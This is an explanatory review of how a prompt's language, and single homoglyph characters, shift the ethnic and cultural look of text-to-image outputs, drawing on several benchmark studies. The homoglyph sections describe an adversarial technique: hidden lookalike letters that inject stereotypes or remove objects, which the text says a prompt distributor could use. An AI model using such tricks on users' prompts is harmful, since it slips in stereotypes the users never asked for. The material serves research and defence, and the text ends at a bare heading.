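# Prompt language as an unintended ethnic and cultural cue in text-to-image models

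## How a prompt becomes an image, and what counts as the same prompt in another language

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train and test most of these models mainly on English, but people use them in many languages. Translating a prompt such as "a photo of a person" can change the faces, clothes and surroundings that the same model produces, often towards a stereotype of the people who speak that language, even though the prompt doesn't ask for this.

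In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) asked MultiFusion, a model that accepts several European languages, for a picture of a doctor, once with the English word "doctor" and once with the German "Doktor". They kept everything else the same, including the seed, a number that determines the random noise from which the picture starts. The two pictures are almost identical except for the person's apparent gender. Switching between other languages can change more than the person's gender. In *AltCLIP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote one prompt in nine languages, again with a fixed seed, for a line drawing of a little girl dressed as an astronaut. They noticed that the images "reflect cultural differences to some extent" and left the matter for later work.

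### The path of a prompt

Some systems first revise the prompt, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that the makers of closed commercial models may simply translate it. If the prompt is not changed, the user's own words go to the next step.

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of character strings. The list for CLIP, the text encoder in early versions of the widely used Stable Diffusion, has 49,152 entries (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Byte-pair encoding builds such a list by starting from very small units and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a body of text, so common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. A list built mostly from English text will therefore tend to hold many English words whole, while a Hindi word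 of similar length may take several tokens. In a German example from Friedrich and colleagues, "Juristin" (a female lawyer) becomes two tokens, a stem and a feminine ending, while "Jurist\*in", a spelling meant to include everyone, becomes three because the star gets its own token.

According to *Long-CLIP* (2024), CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. A long prompt that fits within this limit in English can lose its ending in a language that needs more tokens for the same sentence.

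The text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and its neighbours. The rest of the model receives the prompt only as these vectors, so any trace of the prompt's language in them is passed on along with the meaning.

The image generator comes last. In Stable Diffusion, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AltDiffusion*, describe it, a network called a UNet starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. The vectors steer the removal through a mechanism called cross-attention, which lets each region of the emerging picture draw on the tokens most relevant to it. Another component, the autoencoder, converts the finished result into pixels. The noise estimate that the model uses at each step is usually an exaggerated one:

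estimate = (without prompt) + α × [(with prompt) − (without prompt)], where α is greater than 1.

The UNet estimates the noise both with and without the prompt, and α scales up the difference between the two estimates, which makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. Ye and colleagues made the estimate without a prompt possible by dropping the text from 10% of the examples in part of the training. Because α scales the vectors' whole contribution, the part that comes from the language can't be adjusted separately.

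### What CLIP learned, and how other encoders differ

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford and colleagues fed it batches of N = 32,768 pairs and measured the similarity of every image in the batch to every text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones, roughly a billion per batch. It did this by minimizing the average error on two tasks, picking the right text for each image out of all N and picking the right image for each text.

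This procedure does not specify which features of a caption carry its meaning, so the encoder can learn to use any feature that helps it find the right picture. The caption's language may be one of them.

CLIP's training data leaned heavily towards English. OpenAI collected the image-text pairs using a list of 500,000 search queries, which started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. CLIP is correspondingly weak in other languages. Chen and colleagues report that, on a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, its accuracy was 75.5% with English category names and 1.9% with Chinese ones.

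They built AltCLIP to close that gap. They took XLM-R, a language model trained on multilingual text, and trained it to imitate CLIP's text encoder. They fed an English sentence to CLIP's encoder and its translation to XLM-R, and training reduced the squared distance between the two resulting vectors. They then trained the model further on captioned images. This method explicitly trains an encoder to treat translations alike, whereas CLIP was exposed to other languages only where they happened to appear in its data. Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, distinguish explicit from implicit multilingual encoders on this basis. Ye and colleagues trained an XLM-R encoder in the same way for AltDiffusion, then retrained Stable Diffusion's image generator to work with it, using captions in eighteen languages.

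Other models use a large language model, such as T5-XXL or Flan-UL2, as the text encoder. These encoders learned from text alone, so the image generator has to learn how words relate to images. Some recent models combine a language model with CLIP, including FLUX.1-dev, which *When Cultures Meet* (2025) describes as designed for English prompts.

| Text encoder | What the encoder learned from | Models that use it |
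|---|---|---|
| CLIP or its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP | Images with captions, mostly English | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL |
| XLM-R fitted to CLIP | Text in many languages, then imitation of CLIP | AltDiffusion |
| Language model | Text alone | DeepFloyd IF, Kandinsky 3 |
| CLIP and a language model together | Captioned images for one, text alone for the other | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev |

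### Surface form, semantics and what a neutral prompt leaves open

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, distinguish a prompt's surface form, the language and script it is written in, from its semantics, what it says the picture should show. The model receives both in one string of text. "A photo of a person" and an accurate Finnish translation have different surface forms but the same semantics. They write that, intuitively, prompts with the same meaning should give similar pictures.

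Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) start from a different intuition in *Where Culture Fades*. They want the picture to match the cultural context of the prompt's language. By their standard, a request in Portuguese for a traditional building should produce one with recognisably local features, and a generic building is a failure. The two groups could disagree about which picture in the same pair needs fixing.

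They can disagree because a neutral prompt, one that names no ethnicity, nationality, culture or gender, leaves out details that an image must include. A prompt can simply mention a person, but a photograph of that person has to show particular skin, hair and clothes, and usually a street or a room behind them. The model fills in these details from patterns in its training data, given the vectors it has received. Where the prompt's meaning doesn't settle a detail, even a faint trace of its language in those vectors may be enough to change the result.

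English prompts have defaults too. Friedrich and colleagues display output from two models, which tend to show White men when given an English prompt for an accountant. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the English default looks less like a particular culture because English dominates the training data and American culture is widespread.

### Doctor, Doktor, Doktorin

To isolate the effect of language, a researcher needs two prompts that differ only in surface form, and such pairs are hard to find. The English word "doctor" applies to anyone. In German, "Doktorin" means a woman, while "Doktor" means either a man or, under a convention called the generic masculine, a doctor whose gender is unknown. "Doktor\*in", written with the "gender star", joins the masculine and feminine forms and is meant to include people who are neither men nor women. This convention is disputed, though, and Friedrich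 and colleagues think it is rare in the German text that models learn from.

Suppose a model draws mostly men for "Doktor" and a mixture for "doctor". A stereotype that the model associates with German could explain the difference, but so could the fact that "Doktor" is also the word for a male doctor, and the pictures alone do not show which explanation is right. Friedrich and colleagues, whose benchmark MAGBIG compares nine languages, therefore also use descriptions that avoid the noun, like "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". These descriptions are longer and emphasize an activity, which may well change the picture for reasons unrelated to gender. In German they also still contain a gendered noun, since "Person" is feminine whomever it refers to. Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender, so a comparison that includes them alongside German will have this problem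 in only some of its prompts.

Ordinary mistranslation can also change a prompt's meaning. The astronaut prompt in *AltCLIP* includes the phrase "no background". The French and Spanish versions use "pas d'antécédents" and "sin antecedentes", which refer to a person's record or history, and the Russian version means roughly "no backstory". The Italian and Japanese versions keep the intended sense. Some of the differences among those nine drawings may therefore come from the wording. Ye and colleagues cite the Chinese painter Qi Baishi, whose name can be translated into English as "white stone". In MAGBIG, machine translation first turned "groundskeeper" into "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor", and native speakers corrected about a tenth of the prompts overall.

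Fixed templates keep the structure of the prompts constant but can break the grammar. For "a photo of food", Ventura and colleagues used the Russian "фото еда", which leaves "food" in its dictionary form although Russian requires a different ending after "photo". Holtermann and colleagues instead gave native speakers machine translations and let them rephrase whatever sounded unnatural, as long as the words for "person", "woman" and "man" stayed distinct. The resulting prompts read better, but their structure varies more between languages. Careful translation reduces the differences between two prompts but probably cannot eliminate them.

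### Three tests of what the language does

The simplest experiment is to translate a neutral prompt and compare the images. Ventura and colleagues translate the whole sentence in some prompts and only the key word in others ("a photo of еда"). This kind of test can show that the prompt's language changes the image, but not that the change is wrong, because a neutral prompt has no right answer about ethnicity or dress.

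A prompt can instead name a culture other than the one associated with its language, such as a request in Finnish for a picture of a German person. If viewers take the person in the picture for a Finn, the prompt's surface form has overridden its explicit meaning, which is much harder to defend as a sensible guess about what the user wanted. Holtermann and colleagues built their study on this conflict. Their design treats a nationality as a culture and a language as belonging to one, which is a rough approximation. Ventura and colleagues note that English covers both the United States and the United Kingdom.

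A third kind of test uses prompts that are translated and also contain a geographic cue, meaning an explicit mention of a country or region. For example, a test of "a house in Japan" written in Japanese also needs the same prompt in English, and "a house" in both languages. Comparing the two versions without a country shows the effect of language alone, and comparing the two that name Japan shows what language adds once the country is clear. Shi and colleagues use a related design, with bare nouns and nouns that carry a cultural description, such as "people wearing Chinese clothes", both translated into local languages. Even if language adds little when a prompt names the country, it could still do harm in a neutral prompt, which has no country name to outweigh it.

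## One foreign character in an English prompt

Translating a prompt into another language also changes its words, grammar and length. Replacing a single letter with a foreign lookalike avoids most of these changes. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists them separately as U+006F and U+043E. Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) put homoglyphs into English prompts for image generators and found that a single one could change the apparent ethnicity of the people in a picture.

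The researchers worked mainly with two models from 2022: Stable Diffusion 1.5, run with fixed seeds, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an online service that didn't let users control the seed. Both use CLIP's text encoder, but DALL-E 2 also has a network called the prior, which turns the text vector into an image vector for the generator. The characters came from Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Korean and about ten other scripts, including Armenian, Bengali, Cherokee and N'Ko, a West African script. The researchers also used Latin letters with added marks, such as the Scandinavian "Å" and "ọ", which appears in Vietnamese and several African languages.

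### From "of" to a Korean actress

One of their prompts was "A photo of an actress", with the "o" in "of" replaced by the Korean letter "ㅇ" (U+3147). The word "of" does not describe the actress, and a reader who notices the odd circle will still understand the sentence.

OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer* reproduces the code of CLIP's tokenizer, which converts the text to lower case and splits it into runs of letters. The Korean character counts as a letter, so "ㅇf" stays together as one word. The tokenizer then converts each character into bytes, one for a plain Latin letter and three for "ㅇ", so the altered word has four. The learned merges almost certainly turn a normal "of" into a single token, but the altered word lacks the byte for "o" and becomes a different sequence of up to four tokens. Since every character can be stored as bytes, the tokenizer never has to reject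 one as unknown.

The encoder therefore receives the usual tokens for the rest of the sentence, with unfamiliar fragments where "of" should be. The fragments can also change the vectors of the other tokens, including the one for "actress".

Given the plain prompt, DALL-E 2 produced images of women from various cultural backgrounds. When "ㅇ" replaced the "o", the women looked Korean. When the replacement was a similar round character from Oriya, a script used in eastern India, they looked Indian, and their clothes and jewellery changed too. Stable Diffusion's images changed in similar ways, though sometimes less clearly.

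The effect extends beyond faces. When "A city in bright sunshine" began with a Greek "Α", DALL-E 2 produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of them resembled Athens. An "Å" produced small, colourful houses by the water. "A photo of a flag" gave mostly American flags when written normally, but the Greek letter produced Greek flags and the Cyrillic letter produced a range of European flags. Struppek and colleagues also changed the people in "A police mugshot of a man" and "A photo of a construction worker" to show how someone who distributes ready-made prompts could slip a stereotype into them.

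### What the swap isolates and what it breaks

The original and altered prompts have the same English wording, so the comparison avoids mistranslation and grammatical gender. If the seed is also fixed, any change in the picture must come from the character. But a swap both adds a foreign letter and damages an English word.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) targeted the important words instead in *The Biased Artist*, an earlier version of the work. They replaced the "B" of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with the Cyrillic "В", and DALL-E 2 returned rainy places without the tower. The tokenizer probably removes even the resemblance between the two letters, since the lower-case form of the Cyrillic letter is "в". To remove New York from a picture, they had to alter both words of the name. They could hide any object they tried with letters from any non-Latin script, which suggests that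 the objects disappeared because the word was broken and that culture had little to do with it.

The damage alone is a poor explanation for the ethnic shift in the actress, at least when the altered word is as minor as "of". If it were the cause, every foreign letter in "of" should have roughly the same effect, but different scripts changed her appearance in different directions. According to Struppek and colleagues, letters from Oriya and from Osmanya, a script for Somali, caused no clear cultural shift in Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though they break "of" as thoroughly as the Korean letter does. The model's training captions apparently did not contain these letters.

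The culture a letter evokes also depends on the model. The letter "ọ" made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African. The prompts for both models were short, and Struppek and colleagues note that the effect can weaken or disappear in longer ones. Explicit details such as blond hair can also suppress it, but replacing two or three letters instead of one can strengthen it again.

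### How large the shift is

For their measurements, the team inserted the character between two words instead of replacing a letter. They wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and cities, and ten about other things that vary between cultures, including food, clothing and religion. Each prompt has a gap, as in "A photo of a \_ actress" or "A small \_ town", and they made one version with the character in the gap and one without it. With Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 images from each version of each prompt.

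Their first measure, Relative Bias, uses a separate CLIP model to compare each image with a prompt that names the culture outright, such as "A photo of a Korean actress":

Relative Bias = average of [S(with character) − S(without character)] / S(without character)

S is the cosine similarity between the image and that prompt. If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the Relative Bias is 50%. The team chose a CLIP model trained on different data from the encoder under test to limit circularity.

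Their second measure, the VQA score, is easier to interpret. It is the percentage of images for which BLIP-2, a visual question-answering model, answered yes to a question such as "Do the depicted people have African appearance?" The table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, without and then with the inserted character.

| Inserted character | People | Buildings | Food, clothing, religion and other |
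|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο | 0.8 → 9.8 | 6.9 → 54.5 | 8.9 → 43.3 |
| Cyrillic о | 0.5 → 1.3 | 0 → 10.5 | 1.9 → 8.9 |
| Arabic ه | 4.7 → 45.4 | 0 → 39.1 | 15.8 → 60 |
| Korean ㅇ | 0.8 → 67.7 | 0 → 3.4 | 21.8 → 55.7 |
| "African" ọ | 12.3 → 99.1 | 0.9 → 34.8 | 19.7 → 64.1 |

Each figure is based on 1,000 images, so most of these differences are far too large to be noise. The Greek letter mainly changed buildings and the Korean letter mainly changed people, while the Cyrillic letter had little effect on any subject. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the Cyrillic effect disappeared and the Korean effect grew, to 78.4% for people and 46.4% for buildings.

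The numbers need some care because an inserted character is a cruder change than a hidden swap. It stands where an adjective of nationality would normally go, and Struppek and colleagues compare it to an adjective. Some of the prompts, such as "A photo of the \_ national flag", almost require a nationality there. A person would notice a stray "ㅇ" between two words and might even take it as a hint. The swaps inside "of" test surface form more cleanly, but there are only example pictures for those, so the table probably shouldn't be taken as the size of their effect.

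The scores also depend on which features BLIP-2 associates with "African appearance", and that association may itself be a stereotype. In a related check on Relative Bias, the team replaced "African" with the adjectives for the continent's ten most populous countries. Most gave similar results, but "Egyptian", "South African" and "Algerian" gave low values.

### Encoder or image generator?

Struppek and colleagues hold the text encoder mainly responsible. To test this without making any pictures, they adapted the Word Embedding Association Test, a method for finding out whether two groups of words have different associations. They took ten Latin letters (A), ten Korean letters (B), seven Western words such as "American" and "Berlin" (X), and seven Korean ones such as "Seoul" (Y). For each word w they computed

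s(w) = average cosine similarity to A − average cosine similarity to B

and then the effect size

d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all fourteen words.

A large positive d means the encoder places Latin letters nearer to the Western words and Korean letters nearer to the Korean ones. For CLIP, d was 1.61 for Korean and between 1.81 and 1.86 for Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic. It was lower, 1.07, for the African letters, of which there were only five. All five results were statistically significant. For Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic, the p-value was 0.0003, the lowest this test can give, because there are 3,432 ways to divide fourteen words into two groups of seven and 1/3,432 is about 0.0003. M-CLIP, a version of CLIP with a text encoder trained on about a hundred languages, showed no significant association for any script.

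Cyrillic had the largest effect size in the encoder but the smallest measured effect on the pictures, so a strong association in the encoder doesn't guarantee a strong measured effect in the output. The image generator may make little use of that association, or BLIP-2 may have trouble recognising a Russian appearance.

Struppek and colleagues tied the vectors more directly to images in two other experiments. In one, they subtracted the vector for the Latin "o" from the vector for "ㅇ" and added the difference to the vectors for "A man sitting at a table". The prompt contained only Latin letters, yet the images showed a Korean influence. In the other, they used CLIP models without an image generator to compare twelve photographs of Athens with the caption "A photo of New York". Greek lookalikes in the caption clearly raised its similarity to the photographs. M-CLIP was again much more robust.

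This evidence shows that the encoder supplies a cultural signal. The generator also matters, because it must have learned to turn that signal into a face or a building. Struppek and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the interaction between the two.

### Retraining the encoder to ignore the letters

The best evidence against the encoder comes from the team's remedy, which they call homoglyph unlearning. It changes the encoder and leaves the image generator alone. They start with two copies of CLIP's text encoder, freeze one (E) and train the other (E′) to minimize

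loss = − average cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ over h of [average cos(E(z′), E′(z′ with h))]

Here z and z′ are ordinary English prompts and h is one of the five characters in the table. The first term keeps E′ close to the original encoder on normal text. The second trains E′ to produce the same vectors for a prompt with a homoglyph as the original encoder produces for the all-Latin version. Training ran for 500 steps and took about 25 minutes on one GPU. Each step used 128 ordinary prompts and another 128 for each homoglyph.

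With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the VQA score for people with "ㅇ" fell from 67.7% to 0.8%, the same as without the character. The score for "ọ" fell from 99.1% to 13.9%, and for Greek buildings from 54.5% to 8.3%, both close to their baselines. The training had used swaps inside words, but the remedy also worked for characters standing alone. CLIP's accuracy at sorting photographs dropped slightly, from 69.82% to 68.66%, and FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, rose slightly, from 17.05 to 17.22.

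The remedy covers only the characters on its list. A service could block or convert all non-Latin characters, but people could no longer enter names and places that have no Latin spelling. Struppek and colleagues also suggest multilingual training, and AltDiffusion's results give this some support. With "ㅇ", its score for people rose from 0.3% to 24%, a much smaller jump than Stable Diffusion's. But the Greek letter still raised its score for buildings from 0.8% to 20.5%, and its retrained image generator may also explain part of the improvement.

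### Newer models

These results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and no one appears to have published a replication on the image generators of 2025 or 2026. Holtermann and colleagues tested newer models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, but they changed the language of the whole prompt.

CLIP encoders remain sensitive to small changes in spelling. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes an automatic search for the one or two character changes that most disturb the encoder's output. In SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, two of the five captions the paper shows produced completely different images after such changes. This suggests that the weakness that made Big Ben disappear persisted beyond the first models, although the experiment didn't look at culture.

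*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports more reassuring results for FLUX-1.1-Pro. After small changes to the wording of prompts, the average CLIPScore between images and descriptions fell only from 32.05 to 32.00. But this score could easily miss the effect that Struppek and colleagues found, since a picture of a Korean actress fits "a photo of an actress" as well as a picture of any other actress.

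Many newer image generators use language models as encoders, but the evidence on these models comes from text tasks. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, homoglyphs lowered performance by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.49 for accent marks added to Chinese text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise many homoglyphs and restore the original character, though Google's Gemini failed to identify one version of the digit 7. An image service that has a chatbot rewrite each prompt might therefore remove many foreign letters before they reach the image model.

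## The same concept requested in different languages

Most people who use an image generator in Russian write the whole request in Russian, so prompts with a single foreign letter poorly represent their requests. Ventura and colleagues studied the effect of translating whole prompts and parts of them. Their dataset, CulText2I, contains images of about 200 concepts, requested in ten languages from six models.

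The concepts come from surveys and theories that social scientists use to compare cultures. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people whether they believe in heaven, so "heaven" is on the list. Other entries are objects and places (car, market, church), people (teacher, king, lazy person) and abstractions (thrift, democracy, memory). The languages are English, Spanish, German, French, Russian, Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The models are Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, AltDiffusion, DeepFloyd IF, DALL-E 2, and a hybrid that connects the language model Llama 2 to Stable Diffusion 1.4's image generator.

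The team wrote five kinds of prompt for each concept:

| Kind of prompt | Example for "food" and Russian |
|---|---|
| English reference | a photo of food |
| Fully translated | фото еда |
| Only the concept translated | a photo of еда |
| English with a nationality | a photo of Russian food |
| English with gibberish | a photo of food йкуаскымдо |

The gibberish is a meaningless string in the other language's alphabet, so this prompt tests whether the letters affect the images without any foreign words. Each prompt produced four images, for a total of about 42,000 from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some of the other models received only three of the five kinds of prompt, and DALL-E 2 received about half of the concepts.

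### Measuring which country a picture resembles

One of the team's measures, national association, compares each image with ten English texts such as "a photo with Spanish style", one for each nationality. OpenCLIP supplies the vectors. If s(k) is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for nationality k, then

NA(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(10))]

The ten values add up to 1. Ventura and colleagues average them over the images for each language, then calculate accuracy as the proportion of languages for which the correct nationality has the highest value. This test is lenient because cosine similarities between an image and ten such similar texts tend to be close together, and the correct nationality counts as a match however small its lead.

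When only the concept word was translated, Stable Diffusion 2.1's images matched the expected nationality with an accuracy of 1.0, the same as when the prompt named the nationality in English. For AltDiffusion, whose developers trained its encoder to treat translations alike, Ventura and colleagues report 0.8 for translated prompts and 0.5 for prompts that named the nationality. They probably swapped these two figures, because they also argue that naming the nationality makes up for AltDiffusion's weaker response to language. When AltDiffusion's images from translated prompts matched the wrong nationality, it was always American or German.

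The extrinsic version of the measure uses BLIP-2, the visual question-answering model from the homoglyph experiments, to answer the question "What is the country of origin for the depicted photo?" BLIP-2 could give any answer, so it was unlikely to be right by chance. The score is the share of correct answers after a majority vote over each set of images. Averaged over the six models, it was highest for Russian (0.73) and Hindi (0.69), followed by Chinese (0.44), Arabic (0.42), Greek (0.37), French (0.36), Hebrew and German (both 0.33), Spanish (0.25) and English (0.16).

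These averages probably overstate the effect of language, because they seem to include prompts that name the nationality, although the caption of the results table mentions only translated prompts. DeepFloyd has the highest Chinese score of any model, 0.77, even though Chinese is one of five languages whose characters its encoder lacks. DeepFloyd's reported total of 6,300 prompts also fits this explanation. It equals 30 prompts for each of the 210 concepts, which would be five kinds of prompt in each of the five languages the encoder covers, plus one kind, presumably the one that names a nationality, for each of the other five. On the five languages that DeepFloyd's encoder covers, DeepFloyd averages 0.38 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 averages 0.45.

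BLIP-2 is also poor at identifying the culture an image is meant to show. On a smaller set of images in four languages, GPT-4 with vision identified the intended culture in 69% of cases and BLIP-2 in 45%. Culture is hard to identify even in real photographs. When the team ran the BLIP-2 test on pictures from Google searches such as "Spanish king", the scores were only about 25% higher than for generated images.

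### What human viewers saw

Fifteen annotators judged 1,728 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 2 and AltDiffusion, covering twelve concepts requested in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Each questionnaire page showed four images per language for one concept, and the annotators chose an origin for each group of four from the corresponding cultures and the United States. Three people judged each group, and their majority choice matched the intended culture 74.4% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.4, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

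A third of these prompts named the nationality, and the rest were translated or contained gibberish. Even if the annotators got every prompt with a nationality right, they needed to get roughly 62% of the others right to reach 74.4% overall, whereas guessing among five options would give 20%. This is fairly strong evidence that foreign words or letters can make a picture look like it comes from a particular country. The layout may have helped the annotators, though, since the Russian group is easier to spot next to the Chinese, Spanish and German ones.

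The annotators and BLIP-2 judged the whole picture, so they could have correctly answered "Russia" because of a face, a fur hat, a flag or an onion dome. By a rough count, a little more than a quarter of the concepts name people, many of them personality types such as "lazy person". Ventura and colleagues don't report separate scores for the concepts that name people, so their study is much weaker evidence about the ethnicity of the people in the images than about the images as a whole.

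Another of their measures is closer to dress and setting. BLIP-2 classified each picture as having more modern or more ancient features, and the score is the share classified as modern minus the share classified as ancient. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score was 0.26 for English and 0.13 for Russian, but −0.47 for Greek, −0.51 for Arabic and −0.52 for Hindi. The other models in the results table also had lower scores for Greek and Hindi than for English. BLIP-2's labels matched the human annotators' on 74.8% of the images that both labeled. However, these scores average over different kinds of prompt, so some of the Greek pictures may look ancient more because of the English word "Greek" than because of the Greek language.

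### Letters, nations and shared languages

To test how strongly letters alone could evoke a nationality, the team used an optimization method to search for the most effective gibberish strings of one to ten letters. They did this for six concepts in each language, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. In five languages, the best strings were as accurate as naming the nationality: 100% for Chinese and Hindi, 83% for Arabic, 67% for Hebrew and 50% for Russian. For Spanish and Greek, optimized strings were no better than random ones. Longer strings were not consistently better than shorter ones. Some of this success is built into the method, because the search looked for prompts whose OpenCLIP vectors resembled those of the national-style texts, and national association uses the same texts to score the images.

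A language is rarely spoken in only one country. Spanish is the main language of Mexico, Argentina and Colombia as well as Spain, and a user in Mexico City might find pictures of Madrid no more fitting than pictures of Chicago. For most of the languages, Ventura and colleagues therefore compared Stable Diffusion 2.1's images with up to five nationalities besides the main one listed for that language. They conclude that the model has built-in preferences among these, citing Greek prompts, whose images resembled "Cypriot" style more than "Albanian" style. This is not very surprising, since most Cypriots speak Greek and most Albanians speak Albanian. For Hindi, the main nationality is listed as "Hindi", which is not a nationality, and the alternatives are Trinidadian and Fijian. The test gives little idea of what a Hindi or Spanish speaker in a particular country would see.

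### Distance from English

The team's measure of cultural distance compares an image I with the concept in English:

CD = 1 − cos(I, "a photo of [concept]")

Translated prompts gave the largest distances, and the distance generally grew as more of the prompt was in another language. The growth was strongest in languages with non-Latin scripts, although it varied between models. Greek, Arabic and Hindi stood out in Stable Diffusion 2.1, with normalized scores of 76.16, 75.75 and 75.14. Hebrew stood out in AltDiffusion (74.57) and Chinese in DALL-E 2 (71.4).

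Nothing in the formula refers to culture. A market with Greek signs and costumes would be further from "a photo of market" than a typical English result, but so would an unrelated image, such as a picture of the sea. Ventura and colleagues checked for this problem with 40 concepts that are easy to see in a picture, such as "dog" and "hospital". They used BLIP-2 to describe each image and compared the description with the concept. The match got worse as prompts contained more foreign text. The distance therefore partly measures a loss of meaning, though they do not say how much.

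### Whether a dog is still a dog

Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, measured this loss directly. Their benchmark, CoCo-CroLa, consists of 193 nouns for visible things in English, Spanish, German, Indonesian, Chinese, Japanese and Hebrew. They gave nine models simple prompts of the form "a photograph of …" and generated ten images for each noun in each language. Their main score compares every image from the test language (I) with every image from English (J):

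Xc = average of cos(F(I), F(J)) over all pairs of images

F is CLIP's image encoder. The comparison uses two sets of pictures, so a noun can score well even if individual pictures differ in composition. A high score means the model shows much the same thing in both languages. The table gives averages over all nouns, multiplied by 100.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
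|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |

The English column compares English images with one another, so its scores are a practical upper limit for the other columns. CogView 2, a model trained on Chinese, shows the reverse pattern, scoring 62 for Chinese and 37 for English when the Chinese images are the reference. The cause is evidently the training language rather than some property of English.

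When Saxon and Wang tried two more elaborate prompts, including "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", models failed if one of the nouns had an Xc below 50 and matched its English word poorly. Stable Diffusion's average scores in Chinese, Japanese and Hebrew are very low by that standard.

Saxon and Wang call an error a specific collision when the model has attached the wrong concept to a word. For example, two open-source imitations of DALL-E consistently drew people when given the Japanese word for "dog" and green landscapes when given the word for "airplane". In a generic collision, the model produces similar pictures whatever the word is. DALL-E 2 drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye", and it and two other models drew outdoor scenes that looked vaguely like Israel for the Hebrew words for "dog", "airplane" and "face". Saxon and Wang suspect that the training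 data contained only a small and unrepresentative sample of images with Hebrew captions.

A generic collision can easily be mistaken for a cultural shift. If DALL-E 2 responds to a Hebrew prompt for an eye with a view of the desert, the picture will probably score well as "Israeli style", and its distance from "a photo of eye" will raise the cultural distance. Both measures would then suggest that the model drew an Israeli version of an eye, even though the picture contains no eye. The language still affected the image, but it replaced the prompt's meaning instead of filling in details that the prompt left open.

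Comparing pictures of different concepts can expose this problem. Saxon and Wang measured how closely the images for one noun resemble those for other nouns in the same language, and found unusually high similarity for Hebrew in many of the models. A low Xc by itself is harder to interpret. If a model drew a Japanese house for the Japanese word and an American one for the English word, Xc would probably drop even though both pictures were correct. Saxon and Wang acknowledge that users in different countries may reasonably expect different pictures, especially for words like "face" and "person".

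### Motorcycles and rock music

A faulty translation can have much the same effect as a misunderstood prompt. CoCo-CroLa translated its nouns automatically, using four commercial translation services and a multilingual dictionary. For *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024), fluent speakers checked three of the languages and flagged 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. Some of the flagged translations had only minor problems, such as a Chinese word for "father" that is closer to "daddy", but others changed the subject completely. The Japanese word for "rock" meant rock music, the Chinese word for "table" meant a table of data, and the Spanish word for "tent" usually means a shop.

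The Japanese translation of "bike" was also wrong, and it led AltDiffusion to draw motorcycles where the English prompt gave bicycles. Someone comparing the pictures might conclude that the model associates Japan with motorcycles. With the correct Japanese word, it drew bicycles. The Xc score hardly changed after the correction because the CLIP features it relies on barely distinguish the two vehicles. For "teacher", the benchmark used the Japanese word "sensei", which is also a polite title for doctors and lawyers. If a model had drawn someone in a white coat, the picture could have been mistaken for a Japanese stereotype of teachers.

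Saxon and colleagues then tested whether better translations gave better pictures. For each flagged word, they compared how much the correction increased its similarity to the English word with the change in Xc. Larger corrections led to larger improvements in all three languages in AltDiffusion, and in Spanish in every model they tried. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained mainly on captions in Latin script, corrections in Chinese and Japanese made no reliable difference. They argue that a correct translation is no more useful than an incorrect one when the model can't process the language.

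The researchers had few real errors to work with, so they also created artificial ones in German, Indonesian and Hebrew. In one example, they requested an eye using the Indonesian word for teacher, "guru", and then restored the correct word, "mata". With 1,930 such pairs for each language and model, they again found that corrections mattered more where the model already handled the language well.

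This suggests checking an apparent cultural shift by replacing the noun with an unrelated one from the same language. If the picture keeps its national look and otherwise changes little, the model probably isn't interpreting the noun. The check would be particularly useful for CulText2I's abstract concepts, because it is hard to tell whether a picture shows "thrift".

### A swan in Punjabi

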